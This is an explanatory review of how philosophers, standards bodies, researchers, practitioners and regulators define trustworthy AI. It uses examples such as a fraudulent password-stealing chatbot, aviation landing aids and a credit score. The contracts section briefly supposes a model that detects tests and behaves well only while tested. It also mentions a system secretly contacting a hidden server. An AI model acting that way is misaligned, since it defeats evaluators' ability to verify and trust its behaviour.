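Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness, for people and machines alike, as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They deny that it depends on goodwill or moral responsibility. On their account, a machine gets its obligations from its function. A heart ought to pump blood, and one that doesn't is malfunctioning, though it has no motives. In the same sense, a diagnostic program ought to find tumours.

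On this account, trustworthiness comes in degrees. A system is perfectly trustworthy at a task if it is as strongly disposed as possible to meet its obligations in that task. Someone who calls a system trustworthy without further detail is claiming that it comes close enough to that ideal on the tasks that matter in the conversation. A hospital's patients and its financial backers may therefore have different tasks in mind when they use the word.

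A thing's function can come from its designer's intention or from its history. Knives exist today partly because earlier knives cut well and people benefited, so cutting is a knife's function whatever its designer had in mind. When the two sources conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to history, which lets them criticise bad design. For example, a cancer program deliberately built to crash whenever it encounters an ordinary tumour does what its designer intended, but it isn't trustworthy because it fails at what cancer programs exist to do.

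This works less well for a new kind of product, which is when buyers most need a standard. The first cancer program had no predecessors, so its only function was the one its designer gave it. If that designer had left out ordinary tumours, Simion and Kelp would have had no obvious grounds for complaint.

Their account has a clear advantage over a bare list of aspects because it gives a reason for including one property and not another. For Simion and Kelp, a property belongs on the list if the system needs it to meet its obligations. They think a credit-scoring program plausibly has to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A program for complicated diagnoses may not have to be, since most patients would understand little of the explanation. The list can therefore vary with the product without being arbitrary. Patients might reasonably object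 that they want to understand at least the main reasons for a diagnosis, but the disagreement would then be about what a diagnosis is for, which is a better question to argue about than whether six aspects are too few.

Kelp and Simion argue that an AI system can betray us. They borrow a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will do so tomorrow and be disappointed if he doesn't, but you have no right to feel betrayed, because he never owed you a sandwich. So betrayal involves an expectation about what someone ought to do, not just about what they will do. Kelp and Simion think we can have such expectations of AI systems because machines are subject to norms that come from their functions.

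If falling short of a norm is enough for betrayal, then a washing machine that floods the kitchen has betrayed its owner. Some people will accept this, but Baier's followers will say it leaves out why betrayal hurts, which is that someone who could have cared about us didn't. A washing machine can't care about its owner, so it can fall short of a norm without wronging anyone.

### The fraudulent chatbot and the trustworthy gangster

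The gang's chatbot is a harder problem for Simion and Kelp. Its designers meant it to steal passwords, and if the gang kept building more versions because earlier ones succeeded, theft is also its function by history. On Simion and Kelp's account, the chatbot fully meets its obligations by stealing passwords.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, raises a milder version of this objection. YouTube's recommendation system is designed to keep people watching, and it has sometimes done so by recommending conspiracy theories. If any function can create obligations, the system could be perfectly trustworthy while spreading falsehoods. Simion and Kelp could avoid this result by counting only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as recognising tumours or faces. But then AlphaCode, a program that writes software, could not be trustworthy however good its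 code was, because its function is to be useful.

Kelp and Simion accept that any function counts. They reply that the recommendation system is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. He is a trustworthy gang member, although what he does is abhorrent. In their view, moral rules bear on whether we should use or change such a system, but not on how trustworthy it is.

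This is consistent, but it makes the word "trustworthy" much less useful to the people who most need it. The bank customers want to know whether they can safely give the chatbot a password, not whether it is good at its job. Kelp and Simion can say that it isn't trustworthy as a guardian of passwords, but the same is true of a toaster, since neither has that function. Simion and Kelp do mention that a knife's function arose because knives benefited people, but they don't specify whose benefit counts. If a function had to benefit the people who depend on the system, theft would not qualify as a function.

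Rune Nyrup has proposed an alternative that handles the chatbot better. As Kelp and Simion describe it, an AI system's obligations come from the norms that ought to govern the social practice in which it takes part. The chatbot has replaced a bank clerk, who ought to protect customers' passwords, so the chatbot fails. Kelp and Simion object that this would impose moral duties on any machine that replaces a worker, including a factory press. They also point out that a practice can have unjust aims. Nyrup concedes this, which shows how much his account depends on someone deciding which norms ought to apply. Still, under his account the chatbot fails because it is a fraud, which counts strongly in the account's favour.

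### A separate kind of trust for machines

Zanotti and colleagues think the original argument wrongly assumes that trust in AI must follow the pattern of trust between people. The assumption is common. According to Viehoff (2023), the most prominent philosophical accounts start from cases of one person trusting another. It is not surprising if a theory built on such cases excludes machines.

Defenders of the phrase "trustworthy AI" argue that it is useful because it covers more than accuracy and resistance to attack, which fall under only one of the seven requirements in the EU guidelines. A skin-cancer program may do very well in tests and still work badly on dark skin because its training pictures showed mostly light skin. People also want to know who is responsible if the program's diagnosis is wrong, and technical reliability doesn't cover that.

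They conclude that there are two kinds of trust with a common core. If you ask a colleague to hold a rickety ladder while you climb it, you need her to be reliable, and you also count on her not to let you fall on purpose. Her moral obligation gives you some assurance when you could get hurt. Fairness, transparency and human oversight are supposed to provide a similar assurance with AI. Their account of trust in AI does not extend to lifts and thermostats, which behave more predictably and make fewer decisions that change people's lives.

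Unlike Simion and Kelp, they can easily reject the gang's chatbot. It deceives people and so violates their autonomy, however reliably it works.

Ryan could accept nearly all of this and reply that if trust in AI requires neither goodwill nor responsibility, it is reliance with ethical conditions and should have another name. Zanotti and colleagues answer that "reliance" doesn't convey vulnerability and risk, but someone who relies on a parachute is vulnerable. Their better argument is that extending "reliance" to include ethics would save no effort, because it would require a new way to distinguish this kind of reliance from the ordinary kind. The two sides now agree about what a good system must do and disagree mainly about vocabulary.

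Freiman, whose paper sets out the objection sympathetically, expects the phrase "trustworthy AI" to survive whatever philosophers say. He would rather they study how trust forms in a democracy and what people's distrust reveals about power. That seems sensible, given that legislators have put "trustworthy" in the titles of many policies. Bareis notes that the EU's regulatory framework for AI never defines trust.

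### Trusting the people instead

Other philosophers accept the argument's conclusion and hold that trust in a machine is trust in the people responsible for it. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse really trusts its builders and those who maintain it. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whom Freiman discusses, argues that trust is possible only between peers, and that AI does not require trust as long as people can trace its mistakes to a human being. She does not accept complexity as an excuse for failing to do this, since car companies also build complicated machines, keep records of who did what, and answer for accidents.

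This gives the most natural verdict on the fraud, which is that the gang is untrustworthy and its chatbot is a reliable tool. It also puts the blame on someone who can pay compensation or go to prison.

Judging only the people behind a machine is less helpful when they have all behaved well. Suppose a company builds a triage program, a laboratory tests it and a hospital installs it, all honestly and carefully, but all three miss a flaw that affects patients with a rare condition. The people involved deserve trust, but those patients shouldn't depend on the program, and they need a word for what is wrong with the program itself. "Unreliable" would do here, but it wouldn't fit if the program had worked exactly to a specification that left these patients out.

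Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, requires both that the technology be reliable and that the people and institutions around it be trustworthy. This covers both hidden flaws and fraud. Kelp and Simion object that a network of well-meaning people and reliable machines can still treat some groups unjustly, as institutions have often done without anyone intending it. For example, a bank with well-meaning staff might use an accurate program that draws on data from decades of discrimination. Song could answer that trustworthy people would look for such problems, but trustworthiness would then require competence and effort as well as goodwill.

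Open models make it even harder to know whom to trust. Anyone can download one, alter it and pass it on, and a user several steps later may not know who changed what. Bryson would probably say that nobody should depend on such a model for anything important, which is good advice, although many people will ignore it.

### Contracts

Some definitions avoid the question of motives. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) defines a contract as an explicit commitment about how a system will behave, and calls a system trustworthy with respect to a contract if the system can keep it. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) traces this idea to philosophical work by Hawley and Jonathan Tallant on trust as an expectation that others will keep their commitments.

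Contracts can be specific. Ferrario's examples include keeping accuracy above 90%, limiting the false positive rate across demographic groups to 7.5%, and being available 99.9% of the time in any 30-day period with no interruption longer than ten minutes. A system can keep some of these contracts and break others, so any claim that it is trustworthy must specify what it is trusted to do.

Jacovi and co-authors also define trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This is stricter than requiring only that the system be trustworthy. Suppose a patient trusts an accurate diagnostic program because a famous actor advertises it. The program is trustworthy, but her trust isn't warranted, because she would have trusted a bad program with the same advertisement. A company could test whether trust is warranted by giving some users a version it has secretly made worse, in a setting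 where no one could get hurt. If their trust doesn't fall after they have used it for a while, something other than trustworthiness is producing it.

The definition handles the gang's chatbot well, since the chatbot can keep the gang's contract, "obtain passwords", but not the customers', "protect my account". But the contract that matters to a customer may exist only in the customer's mind. Ferrario notes that a system's designers typically specify its contracts, and they can choose ones that are easy to keep. Simion and Kelp make a similar complaint about Hawley's theory, under which people are trustworthy as long as they fulfil any commitments they take on. A self-driving car that never committed to taking anyone anywhere would meet that condition, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

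The word "can" is also a problem, because a person who can repay a loan but doesn't intend to isn't trustworthy. The difference between being able to do something and actually doing it hardly matters for an old-fashioned image classifier, which does whatever it can do whenever it gets the right input. It matters a great deal for a model that detects tests and changes its behaviour, because the model might show in every test that it can keep a contract and then break it in use. Simion and Kelp's definition is better here because it requires a disposition to meet obligations, not just the ability.

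### Whose expectations?

ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary from 2022, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary that the European standards bodies adopted, uses almost the same words. Neither definition mentions motives, so Ryan's argument doesn't apply to them. Both also require verifiability, which Jacovi's definition does not. A program that keeps every commitment, but in a way that nobody can check, is trustworthy under Jacovi's definition but not under the ISO/IEC ones.

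The standard's weak point is its reliance on "expectations", which can be too low. Suppose patients at a badly run clinic are used to wrong diagnoses, and the clinic installs a program that is wrong a third of the time. The program meets their expectations, and a survey together with the error rate would verify this. The same program would fail the standard at a better clinic. A company can also lower expectations on purpose, for instance by printing "may contain errors" under every answer its chatbot gives. The warning makes the chatbot more trustworthy under the standard without improving its answers.

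Expectations can also be mistaken. If drivers believe that their car's lane-keeping system will stop at red lights, the system fails to meet their expectations even if it keeps to its lane perfectly. Counting this against the system makes some sense, because a system that people misunderstand is dangerous to depend on, and it gives the maker a reason to write a clear manual, which could correct the misunderstanding. But not every mistaken expectation should count against a system. A weather app is not at fault if a few customers expect it to predict earthquakes.

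The hardest problem is that stakeholders want different things. A landlord expects a tenant-screening program to reject anyone who might fall behind on rent, while an applicant who missed two payments during an illness expects it to take the illness into account. No screening program is likely to qualify as trustworthy if it must meet everyone's expectations, but if it only has to meet some people's, whoever picks the stakeholders decides the result. Under that definition, even a gang's chatbot could qualify as trustworthy if the gang counted only its own members as stakeholders.

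Hawley's sandwich example suggests repairing the definition by taking "expectations" to mean what people are entitled to demand. If the word means predictions, a system can count as trustworthy just because people expect little of it. Under the repaired definition, the patients at the bad clinic are entitled to better, the weather app's customers have no complaint, and the gang has no claim. But someone then has to decide what people are entitled to, usually by drawing on law and ethics, so the repaired definition would need much of what the EU guidelines include in theirs.

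### When an updated system is still the same one

People usually judge a system's trustworthiness once, then keep relying on the system as it changes. Ferrario's 2025 paper uses trustworthiness to decide whether a system is still the same one after such changes. His 2026 paper applies this idea to the AI Act, using the example of a triage program that is retrained every night.

Ordinary objects raise the same question. If a shipyard replaces every plank of a ship, is it still the same ship? For AI, Ferrario argues, the physical parts matter little, because developers routinely retrain models and move them between computers. What matters is a system's function and its trustworthiness profile, which is the full set of contracts it has to keep. He also assumes a measure τ of how well the system keeps them. For a simple system with the single contract "keep accuracy above 90%", τ might be

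- 1 if accuracy is at least 90%,
- 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%,
- 0 if it is lower.

Let x be a system at time t₁, and y a system at time t₂, where both went into service at the same moment. They are the same system of their kind if and only if they have the same function, the same profile and

τₓ(t₁) = τᵧ(t₂).

Comparing a system with itself at two times shows whether it has survived a change.

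In one of Ferrario's examples, two hospitals buy copies of a program that finds small fractures in X-rays. One hospital retrains its copy often, with varied data and careful tests, while the other does so rarely and carelessly. After a while the second copy is worse, and by Ferrario's criterion the two are no longer the same system, even if they share a name and maker. A patient at the second hospital can therefore learn very little from a certificate for the product.

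More strangely, the τ above implies that a program that falls from 99% accuracy to 90% remains the same system, while one that falls from 90% to 89% becomes a different one. Ferrario suggests defining τ so that small variations don't affect it, but any measure with steps has a point where a small change alters the result. He also describes two parcel-sorting machines that run different models and may differ in accuracy and safety. If their overall levels of trustworthiness are equal, they count as identical, and he admits that the warehouse's managers find this hard to accept. Their objection is reasonable, because a worker standing beside the machines would care which one was safer. A single number doesn't show that, and a weighted sum of aspects may not show it either.

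In another example, a bug makes a fitness app give some users worse advice. Engineers replace the model and restore the app to its original level, and the marketing team wants to sell it as a new product at a higher price. Ferrario thinks calling it new is justified, "at least metaphysically", because the original app did not persist. Yet the formula compares only two moments, and the app's function, profile and level are the same before the bug and after the repair. Ferrario also refers to a continuous path between the two moments, which the bug presumably broke. Customers may care less about whether the app is metaphysically new than about why they should pay more after the company repairs a fault it caused.

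The account takes the contracts as given, so it gives no way to judge whether they are good. If the gang's chatbot steals passwords at a constant rate, it still counts as the same system and matches its own profile perfectly. An auditor can use Ferrario's criterion to determine when an earlier judgment no longer applies, but not whether that judgment was right.

### What the dispute changes in practice

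Most of this dispute has little effect on testing. A hospital would want to know how often a triage program misjudges patients over 80, whether it agrees with Ryan or with Simion and Kelp. The dispute matters more for what buyers put in writing and whom people blame when something goes wrong.

A buyer persuaded by Ryan might replace "trustworthy" with "reliable" in a tender. If the buyer changes nothing else, a supplier could then meet the tender with a program that works exactly as specified but leaks patients' records. The tender still has to require privacy, fairness and oversight, whatever heading they appear under.

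The strongest practical reason to take the objection seriously is the risk of misplaced blame. Freiman warns that people who call machines trustworthy may come to hold them responsible, which lets the humans involved escape blame. After a death, for example, a hospital could say that "the AI let us down". Naming the responsible party would prevent this. One could say instead, "The supplier guarantees that the program misses no more than one emergency in a thousand, and will compensate patients if it misses more." This attributes nothing to the machine that Ryan would deny, and a patient's family would know whom to sue.

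Kelp and Simion see the opposite risk, that people who don't trust diagnostic programs that are better than doctors may refuse to use them and die of cancers the programs would have found. This is a good reason to want patients to use accurate programs, but not a reason to think the programs are trustworthy in Baier's sense. Kelp and Simion also offer no evidence that patients' decisions depend on whether philosophers call the programs trustworthy. A frightened patient is more likely to ask how often the program is wrong and whether a doctor will also look at the scan.

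## How researchers, governments and practitioners use the term

Some researchers have counted how people use the word "trustworthy", and their results seem at first to contradict each other. One team found that AI researchers write about reliability more than about any other part of trustworthiness, and another found that they hardly mention it.

### Ten policy documents and 322,209 papers

Toney-Wails and colleagues read ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States and marked the terms each used to describe trustworthy AI. Six terms appeared consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

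They then searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms related to trustworthiness. About 14% of the papers (322,209) contained at least one. In 2021, 14,812 papers mentioned reliability and 276 mentioned accountability. Four of the governments' six terms were among the five that appeared least often in these papers.

Toney-Wails and colleagues still concluded that the differences "do not represent substantial disagreements", because they gave more weight to what people meant by a term than to how often they used it. For each of the 13 terms, they read the 50 most cited papers of 2021 and compared their usage with NIST's. Most papers on privacy, fairness, transparency and robustness used the term as NIST does.

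The governments' definitions also differed mainly in detail. In the Canadian documents, fairness means fair procedure, including a right to be heard and to receive reasons, while the other four countries define it in terms of discrimination. A benefits program that approved men and women at equal rates but gave rejected applicants no chance to reply might therefore count as fair in those countries but not in Canada. It is reasonable to call this a difference of detail because a government could fix it by adding a sentence to its policy.

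But this is agreement about the ingredients, and it leaves open what to do when they conflict.

The choice of countries also made agreement likely. Toney-Wails and colleagues wanted to inform American diplomacy, so they considered only close allies of the United States that were among the biggest investors in AI, which ruled out China. All five countries had accepted the OECD's recommendation on AI. France and Germany reached the shortlist but not the final sample.

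### How the search terms shaped the result

Toney-Wails and colleagues took their 13 search terms from NIST's framework, but added "trust" and dropped "valid" and "accurate", which almost any AI paper might use. Dropping them was sensible, but "accurate" might otherwise have replaced "reliable" as the top-ranked term. None of the terms covers lawfulness, human oversight or the environment, so a paper about stop buttons counted only if its abstract also mentioned a covered topic such as safety. A search based on the EU's seven requirements would have found different papers.

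Many of the words also have other uses. The same three researchers warned about this in an earlier brief, *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023). About a third of the "reliability" papers they read were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a mathematical sense unrelated to discrimination. One of the "safety" papers described a program that detects whether workers are wearing helmets.

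These problems don't fully explain the gap between reliability and accountability. If half of the reliability papers were irrelevant and all of the accountability papers were relevant, reliability would still be about 27 times as common. It is less clear what the gap means, because a typical abstract claimed that "our method produces reliable results", which means that an experiment went well. Its authors may have had no opinion about what makes AI trustworthy.

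### The opposite ranking at two ethics conferences

For *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues searched the 2018 to 2025 papers of two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, and found 235 that contained "trustworthiness". They kept the 43 that did more than call for trustworthiness, for example by defining or measuring it. Transparency featured in 21 of these, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and safety and reliability in only three each.

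Reliability came first in one study and close to last in the other. Neither ranking describes AI research as a whole, and much of the difference probably comes from where the researchers looked. People who submit papers to FAccT, which stands for "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency", tend to work on those subjects.

Mehrotra and colleagues sorted the 43 papers' ideas of trustworthiness into seven themes:

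- transparency
- benchmarks, audits and compliance
- people's tendency to see AI as human
- ethical considerations, including fairness
- effects on society, and regulation
- justified reliance on a system's reliability and robustness
- definitions taken from psychologists or standards bodies

Mehrotra and colleagues see a "fundamental tension" between the themes of transparency and reliability. An opaque program with an excellent record is trustworthy if the test is reliability, but not if it is transparency. Researchers who attend the same conferences disagree about whether explanation is necessary. The division is uneven, with ten papers listed under transparency and three under reliability.

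That count depends on how they sorted the papers. One of the ten defends a version of computational reliabilism, the theory that a good record can justify believing an opaque system, so it seems to belong on the other side. Such sorting is hard to do consistently. When three researchers first coded a quarter of the papers independently, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and reached 0.91 only after they discussed their differences.

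Mehrotra and colleagues also looked at whether the papers supported their claims with evidence. They use "verification" to mean showing with evidence that a system has the stated properties, and "validation" to mean showing this in real use. This standard is looser than the mathematical guarantee that engineers have in mind, but 34 of the 43 papers reported neither verification nor validation. About a third of all the papers were normative and would not be expected to include a test, which still leaves about twenty empirical papers without one. Eight of the nine papers that did check something used surveys, interviews or user studies, which mainly measure perceived trustworthiness.

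### Definitions for language models

Researchers who study language models have not settled on a definition of trustworthiness. For *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) collected 2,006 publications on trust or ethics in generative AI, then read the 68 with "trust" or a related word in the abstract. Only 18 of those 68 defined trust or trustworthiness, explicitly or implicitly.

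Some of the 18 have little in common. One defines trust as believing that a statement is credible or accurate. Another concerns whether a model detects that it lacks the evidence to answer a question. A third concerns how realistic content looks and whether people already trust its source, both of which a skilled forger could exploit. Six build on Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model of trust within organisations, in which people judge one another's ability, benevolence and integrity. One of those six warns that applying "benevolence" to software risks treating it as human.

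Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues report that transparency was the term most often associated with trustworthy AI, with 12 mentions, followed by explainability and reliability with nine each. This ranking is shaky, and it is weaker evidence than the variety of the 18 definitions they list. They say the counts come from the synonyms beside those definitions, but transparency appears in only five of the entries and reliability in six. They also searched a single database, which left out preprints, and couldn't read some paywalled papers.

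### What practitioners mean

People who build and buy software gave more uniform answers. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), three research teams interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, from fields including telecommunications, defence, car making, banking and government. Most described a trustworthy system as one that consistently does what it is supposed to do and nothing else. As an example of an untrustworthy system, a defence architect described one that does its job but also communicates with "some secret server somewhere".

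This definition is nearly the same as the first one in *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 American report. Like reliability, it depends on who decides what the system is supposed to do.

The agreement is loose, because some interviewees added their own requirements to the short definition. One in financial technology added privacy and compliance with the law, one in banking wanted a process that auditors could trace, and one in educational technology wanted human oversight. With these additions, the definition starts to look like a multi-aspect framework.

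The practitioners disagreed more about how to establish that a system is trustworthy. Bosch and colleagues distinguish four approaches. Some organisations watch results in use. A company that plans airline crews' schedules, for example, hears from crew members who wonder why they didn't get a better schedule. Others rely on staged tests. A consultant on underwater vehicles recalled that engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the tests, and it went off course until its kill switch stopped it. The defence architect thought success had to be judged in terms of probability, with an agreed margin of error and constant monitoring for drift.

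The fourth approach is containment, which means treating the AI model as untrustworthy and building safeguards around it. For example, the team behind one national government's online services masks personal data before it reaches the model. This team thinks a system can be trustworthy even if nobody trusts the AI model inside it, so its members could reject the phrase "trustworthy AI" and still satisfy a customer who asked for trustworthy AI.

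Bosch and colleagues found interviewees largely through their own professional networks and chose them for variety, so the sample doesn't represent the industry. All three teams also used language models to summarise the interviews, though they checked the summaries.

The interviewers' questions may also have affected the answers. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, none of them machine-learning engineers. They designed the study around the EU's seven requirements and sorted most of the answers under them. Thirteen of the 15 called explainability a challenge and 12 raised the risk of embedded bias, neither of which is in the short definition that Bosch and colleagues heard. Ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith, and two said auditors were under financial pressure to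 approve it. The study is useful evidence of what worries people in the industry, but weak evidence that they would define trustworthiness by the EU's list if nobody had shown it to them.

### Four worldviews

Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, argue that better drafting won't produce an agreed definition. They think people disagree because they have different worldviews, and with them different ideas of how anyone comes to know that trust is deserved. *The epistemologies of trust* names four:

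| Worldview | How it treats trust | What someone who holds it might ask about a hospital's triage program |
|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | As metrology, the science of measurement | What is the error rate, and how precisely has anyone measured it? |
| Relational | As a matter of agency and a social contract | How do patients and nurses deal with the program, and what do they owe one another? |
| Critical | In opposition to power | Who chose the program, and can patients refuse it? |
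| Pragmatic | As "pedestrian verification" | Does it hold up when staff check it in their daily work? |

The questions in the last column are illustrations. The relational view differs most from an engineer's. Joubin holds that trust is "not a simple property of a machine" but something that develops between a user and an application, according to *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), a summary by the Elliott School, where Joubin teaches.

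Broniatowski and colleagues call trust a "boundary object", a term Star and Griesemer introduced in a 1989 study of a natural history museum. Amateur collectors and professional biologists at the museum could work together on the same specimens without agreeing on what the specimens were for. "Trustworthy AI" may work in a similar way. A minister, an engineer and a campaigner can all sign a declaration in favour of it, but their agreement breaks down when they have to decide whether a particular program may go on sale.

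The argument grew out of discussions among institute heads at one university, George Washington. It plausibly describes the disagreement, but does not measure how many people hold each view or whether most people hold only one. Many nurses, for example, would probably ask all four questions in the table.

*Between map and maze*, a review of 82 papers on healthcare AI, identifies 16 that treat trust as relational and as a process. The other 66 concentrate on principles, technical distinctions, measurements or the adjustment of users' trust. The reviewers favour the relational view and criticise the majority for leaving out the institutions around the technology, so a less committed reader might have divided the papers differently.

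### One idea or several

Researchers, governments and practitioners may share a single idea of trustworthy AI, roughly that it is reasonable to depend on a system, and emphasise different parts of it. Or they may be using the same term for different ideas.

The common terms in the policy documents and the short definition that practitioners gave suggest a shared idea of trustworthy AI, but studies of what people apply the word to suggest that their ideas differ. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, based on interviews with a fairly uniform group of participants in the UK, notes that "trustworthy" can describe technology that works, a person who operates it responsibly, or success in winning users' trust. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) found that papers on fairness and transparency mostly discuss trust in the technology, but often blend this with trust in the organisation behind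 it.

An experiment could help show whether different groups mean different things by "trustworthy" or share one idea and differ only in emphasis. Counting words can't settle this, because groups would favour different words in either case. Researchers could tell engineers, officials and patients about a program that books hospital appointments, and ask each group how trustworthy it is. They could then change one fact at a time, making the program less accurate, harder to understand, illegal or friendlier. If the groups share one idea, a change that matters a lot to one group should matter at least a little to the others. If officials call the illegal version untrustworthy and engineers don't change their rating at all, the two groups probably mean different things by the word.

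For the friendlier version, the researchers would also need to ask whether friendliness ought to count toward trustworthiness, because people who use "trustworthy" to mean that a program deserves trust may still be swayed by a pleasant manner. Unless being friendly is part of the program's job, only people who use the word to mean perceived trustworthiness should say yes.

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed another test for disputes about words, banning the disputed word and seeing what disagreement remains. Suppose an engineer calls the booking program trustworthy and an official says it isn't. Without the word, they might agree that the program is accurate, that it breaks a data protection rule, and that the hospital should stop using it until it complies. If so, they were using the word differently. If they still disagree about whether the hospital should use it, they disagree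 about how much the law matters compared with accuracy.

None of these studies ran either test. On the present evidence, most governments and practitioners seem to share an idea and differ in emphasis, while authors who mean that users feel trust seem to be using the term for a different idea. The relational view, that trustworthiness exists only between a program and its user, is harder to place. It implies that the same program could be trustworthy for an experienced nurse and untrustworthy for a new one. An engineer could accept this as a point about intended use and write the necessary training into the requirements. But if trustworthiness depends on the relationship each nurse develops with the program over time, nobody could certify it before release, and the engineer and the relational theorist would have different ideas of it.

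## The definitions applied to an aircraft system, a credit score and a chatbot

How far anyone can judge trustworthiness before release depends on the product. A camera system that finds runways has one task, and an aviation authority can refuse to let it fly. A credit score also has one task, but the people it affects most did not buy it. A general-purpose chatbot has no particular task, and its maker largely decides when to release it.

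### A landing aid

Huang and colleagues named the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as an example of an authority that a manufacturer has to convince. EASA has since worked out what it would want from the maker of an AI system, which is more than certification and explanation. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) bases trustworthiness on four themes: assurance, explainability, human oversight and ethics. Assurance means evidence that the system does its job safely under the conditions its maker has declared.

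The amount of evidence depends on how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the system has. EASA distinguishes four levels, which would apply to landing roughly like this:

| Level | Role of the AI | Landing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts recordings of past landings |
| 1 | Assists a person | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
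| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Flies the approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands an aircraft with no pilot on board |

Aviation's usual method of tracing requirements to code doesn't work for neural networks, so EASA set out a substitute called learning assurance in a concept paper. The paper's second issue, published in March 2024, includes a landing system by the Swiss company Daedalean among its worked examples. The maker of a runway detector first has to show that its pictures cover the system's operating conditions. Six kinds of weather, four of light, ten of runway and five distances make 1,200 combinations, so even a million pictures could include none of a snow-covered grass runway at dusk.

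The maker then trains the network and tests it on pictures not used in training. The maker tests it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer, because that computer may store the network's parameters less precisely and so change some of its answers.

The concept paper also separates explanations by audience. Engineers and accident investigators need records that let them analyse the system's behaviour afterwards. Pilots need explanations they can use during the flight, such as a warning that low cloud has made the runway outline unreliable. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish investigation from manual, except that the pilot's explanation arrives in time to act on it.

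EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. A pilot who formally controls the landing but has two seconds to notice a wrongly placed outline is unlikely to save it.

### What ethics adds to a landing aid

EASA took much of its ethics assessment from the EU guidelines, and the 2024 concept paper includes the ALTAI questions, adapted to aviation. Applicants have to consider, among other things, unfair bias, data protection, environmental impact, users' attachment to the system and the loss of human skills.

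Skills matter most for a landing aid, because pilots who follow an outline on every approach may get worse at finding a runway by eye, which they will need to do when the aid fails. Privacy matters if the system records the crew. If an accurate landing aid secretly sent cockpit recordings to the airline's personnel department, the original formula of Huang and colleagues would give a certifier no reason to object, but EASA's ethics assessment would.

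Fairness between sexes or ethnic groups is much less relevant to an aid that outlines runways. If most of the training pictures came from European airports, the aid might work badly in Africa, but an engineer would have to fix that gap in the data even without a fairness requirement. The question about attachment, which is important for a chatbot that talks to lonely people, seems hardly relevant to a runway outline.

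An ethics assessment does not change the central technical problem. The maker still has to show that the detector finds runways, and no environmental analysis can make up for a missed runway. EASA holds that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", so its framework adds grounds for refusing a landing aid without weakening the existing ones.

Much of this is still guidance. In November 2025, EASA published proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. They contain general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA plans a second proposal to connect this general framework to existing aviation regulations, according to a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares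 for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

In June EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3 and to systems that learn by trial and error. Until there are binding rules, the agency can use its guidance in individual certification projects.

A Level 1 landing aid with good evidence, trained crews and no hidden recording could qualify as trustworthy under all three families of definitions. They would mostly lead to the same judgment because the aid has a narrow function and its makers, pilots and passengers want nearly the same thing from it.

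### An accurate credit score that treats groups unequally

Borrowers and banks have less similar interests. Suppose a bank's program accurately predicts who will fall behind on a loan. A laboratory has confirmed that it meets its specification, and every rejected applicant gets a faithful explanation. One input is the time since the applicant's last break from full-time work, which lowers the scores of many women who took parental leave. The program approves 70% of men and 56% of women.

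If the bank dropped this input, approvals of women would rise to 66%, and the share of borrowers who default would rise from 3.0% to 3.1%. On 100,000 loans of 10,000 euros each, that is 100 extra defaults, which would cost the bank at most 1 million of the 1 billion euros it lent.

This program meets the original certification-and-explanation definition, since its explanations are truthful about the career break. It fails Huang's wider version only if the certifier sets a fairness limit that the program does not meet.

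The EU guidelines reject the program most firmly. It disadvantages women for a very small gain, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of fairness, so it fails the ethical component even if a court would find it lawful. It probably also fails the legal component.

An EU directive of 2004 bans sex discrimination in access to goods and services. It also bans rules that never mention sex but put women at a particular disadvantage, unless they serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, but the bank would struggle to show that it needs an input that lowers the default rate by a tenth of a percentage point. If dropping the input doubled the default rate, the bank would have a much better case, and the same gap between men and women might be lawful.

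Accuracy is a weaker defence when a company bases a decision directly on sex. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different prices if accurate statistics supported the difference. In Finland, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit for an online purchase after scoring him partly on his sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence. He would have qualified had he been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. Finland's equality tribunal prohibited the practice in 2018 and backed the order with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

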